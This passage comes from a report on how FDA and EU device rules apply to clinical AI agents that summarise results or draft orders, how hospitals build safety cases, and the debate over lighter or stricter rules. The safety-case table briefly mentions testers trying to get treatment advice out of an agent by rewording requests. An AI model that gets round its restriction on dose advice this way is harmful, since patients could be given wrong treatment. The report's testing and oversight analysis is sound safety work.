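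**Summarising results.** The FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that meet the third criterion, and it doesn't treat software that only displays medical information as decision support at all. The boundary is less clear when a summary interprets a series of results. In the FDA's examples, software can interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggest several options for fluids without being a device. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin results over 24 hours is a device, partly because the FDA regards those results as a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements. A summary stating that a patient's potassium has risen over four tests since yesterday falls somewhere between the two examples.

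Urgency also matters, because a doctor preparing for next week's clinic has time to open the original results, but a doctor treating a collapsed patient doesn't. FDA officials said at the briefing that use in acute care doesn't automatically make software a device, so the maker has to consider the particular decision.

The EU position is even less clear. Listing every result in date order looks like simple retrieval, but a language model that chooses which results are important enough to mention is closer to interpreting them, even if it never suggests a diagnosis. If doctors are meant to base treatment on the agent's summary, the maker has only a weak argument that the agent just helps them navigate the record.

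Even class I software might be high-risk under the AI Act. The MDCG's table shows that ordinary class I devices are not high-risk. But the law firm Osborne Clarke, commenting on the EU's draft guidelines, argues that makers of class I software can't use self-certification to avoid high-risk status. The Commission published those guidelines in May 2026 as a draft for comment, so a maker shouldn't rely on either reading without advice.

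NHS England advised in 2025 that AI scribes that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to be medical devices. The same reasoning could easily extend to tools that summarise patient records.

**Drafting an order.** An agent that reads a low potassium result and drafts an order for a particular supplement and dose is proposing a specific treatment, so in the United States it fails the third criterion. The FDA's policy on single recommendations might not help, because a doctor could also give potassium by drip or stop the drug that is lowering it. The agent would be more likely to meet the criterion if it listed these options and let the doctor choose. Urgent treatment is different, and the FDA's examples of devices include software that assesses a patient for digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote.

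The EU's revised MDCG guidance includes a similar example. According to LexBlog, the example is software within a record system that analyses a patient's data and recommends therapy, which makes the software a medical device. It would be at least class IIa, and probably higher for drugs where a wrong dose could kill.

If the doctor chooses the drug and dose and the agent only fills in the form, the agent isn't recommending anything, so it may fall outside device law. But it could still enter the order in the wrong chart, so the hospital needs much the same evidence about patient matching and duplicate orders whether or not device law applies.

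A single chat agent may do all three jobs. Regulators look at the intended purpose, and OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* advises makers to write it down before making decisions about the code. An agent's software also has to enforce that purpose. A label reading "not for treatment decisions" does little if the agent answers when a doctor asks what dose to give.

### How to build a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A folder of test reports isn't a safety case, because a reader can't tell which claims the reports support. The author has to make a claim, break it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and give evidence for each. The author then looks for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim or its evidence.

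"The summariser is safe" is too vague to test. For the agent that summarises results, a hospital might claim:

> Version 3 of the summariser is safe enough for doctors on adult medical wards to use in routine reviews of one patient's laboratory results from the past 12 months.

This excludes children, emergencies and advice on treatment. The author then goes through the hazard log and makes sure that at least one supporting claim deals with each serious hazard. A short version might look like this:

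| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every value has the right patient, date and unit | Software copies values from the record, and testers compare 3,000 of them with the laboratory system | Some results exist only as free text, so the model has to retype them |
| The summary includes every important result | Software lists all abnormal results and confirms that each one appears | Results from one laboratory never reach the record server |
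| The agent doesn't recommend treatment | Testers try several hundred direct and indirect requests for advice | A doctor gets a dose by rewording the question |
| The agent can't read another patient's record | Security staff try to reach other patients' data | One version of the software bypasses the usual permission check |
| Doctors catch enough of the remaining errors | Doctors review summaries seeded with errors that had passed the software checks | The seeded errors are too obvious, or doctors take more care because they know about the test |
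| The hospital will notice if the agent gets worse | Staff check a random sample every month and repeat the tests after each update | The supplier changes the model without notice, or the sample is too small |

The evidence for the first supporting claim shows why design matters as well as testing. If 3,000 values are checked and none is wrong, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, by the rule of three. If doctors request 5,000 summaries a month, each with 20 values, that rate would mean 100 wrong values out of 100,000 every month. Having ordinary software copy each value, then inspecting and testing that software, is usually easier than checking many more values.

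A hospital can sometimes still launch the agent after finding a defeater. If it discovers that results from outside laboratories arrive as scanned letters, it can fix the problem or narrow the claim to its own laboratory's results. If it narrows the claim, the screen should show doctors that outside results are missing. The hospital shouldn't keep the original claim and rely on doctors to remember the gap.

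Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system to go live, so someone else should try to find flaws in the case. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, and that they had missed serious dangers. A hospital that has already announced its new agent could easily make the same mistake.

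### The case for lighter rules

Delaying approval can also harm patients. Suppose an agent would find 60 patients whose overdue medication reviews staff have missed. If approval takes six months, those patients wait six months longer, and the delay won't appear in any incident report. Clinicians also lose the time a tool such as Duke's Scout would have saved them.

American regulators have moved in this direction. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts complaints that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions with no clear basis in the statute and held back useful software. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) quote the FDA commissioner as saying the 2026 revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They note that the agency did not ask for public comment,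 which is unusual for revisions of this size.

Good local governance can also find problems that a regulator would miss. Pathology results were missing at Saint-Luc because of the hospital's own indexing, so a national review of the product would probably not have found the problem. Local teams can re-test an agent within days of a model update. If a regulator had to approve each new model, hospitals might have to keep using an older, less accurate one while they waited.

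### The case for stricter rules

The best examples of local governance come from places like Duke and Stanford, which have their own engineers and researchers. Many hospitals have neither, and many also lack a dedicated data environment for testing AI. If each hospital has to test the same product alone, most will repeat the same basic work and some will skip it. An outside body could test the product once, and each hospital would then test it only with its own codes, data and staff.

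Clinician review is also a weak safeguard, yet American law relies on it heavily. Under the FDA's fourth criterion, software can avoid regulation partly because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. But clinicians miss many errors even when they have the source open. The FDA recognises automation bias and may ask a developer for usability tests, but at the March briefing officials said the agency had no specific recommendations on what such tests should show. A developer can therefore give clinicians all the right information without measuring whether they catch errors. Requiring a test with deliberately planted errors would close much of that gap and take far less time than a full device review.

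The argument about sign-off is strongest for agents that draft orders, because a missed error can hurt someone within hours. It is much weaker for agents that produce counts for a budget, so it doesn't justify the same review for every agent.

Stricter rules also have to be enforceable. England already requires safety cases, but according to a summary on Mediformatica, a council of clinical safety officers warned in January 2025 that patients could be at risk because health care organisations had failed to follow the standards. A hospital without enough trained safety officers may produce the required documents without doing the necessary testing, so any new duty would need funding for staff to carry it out.
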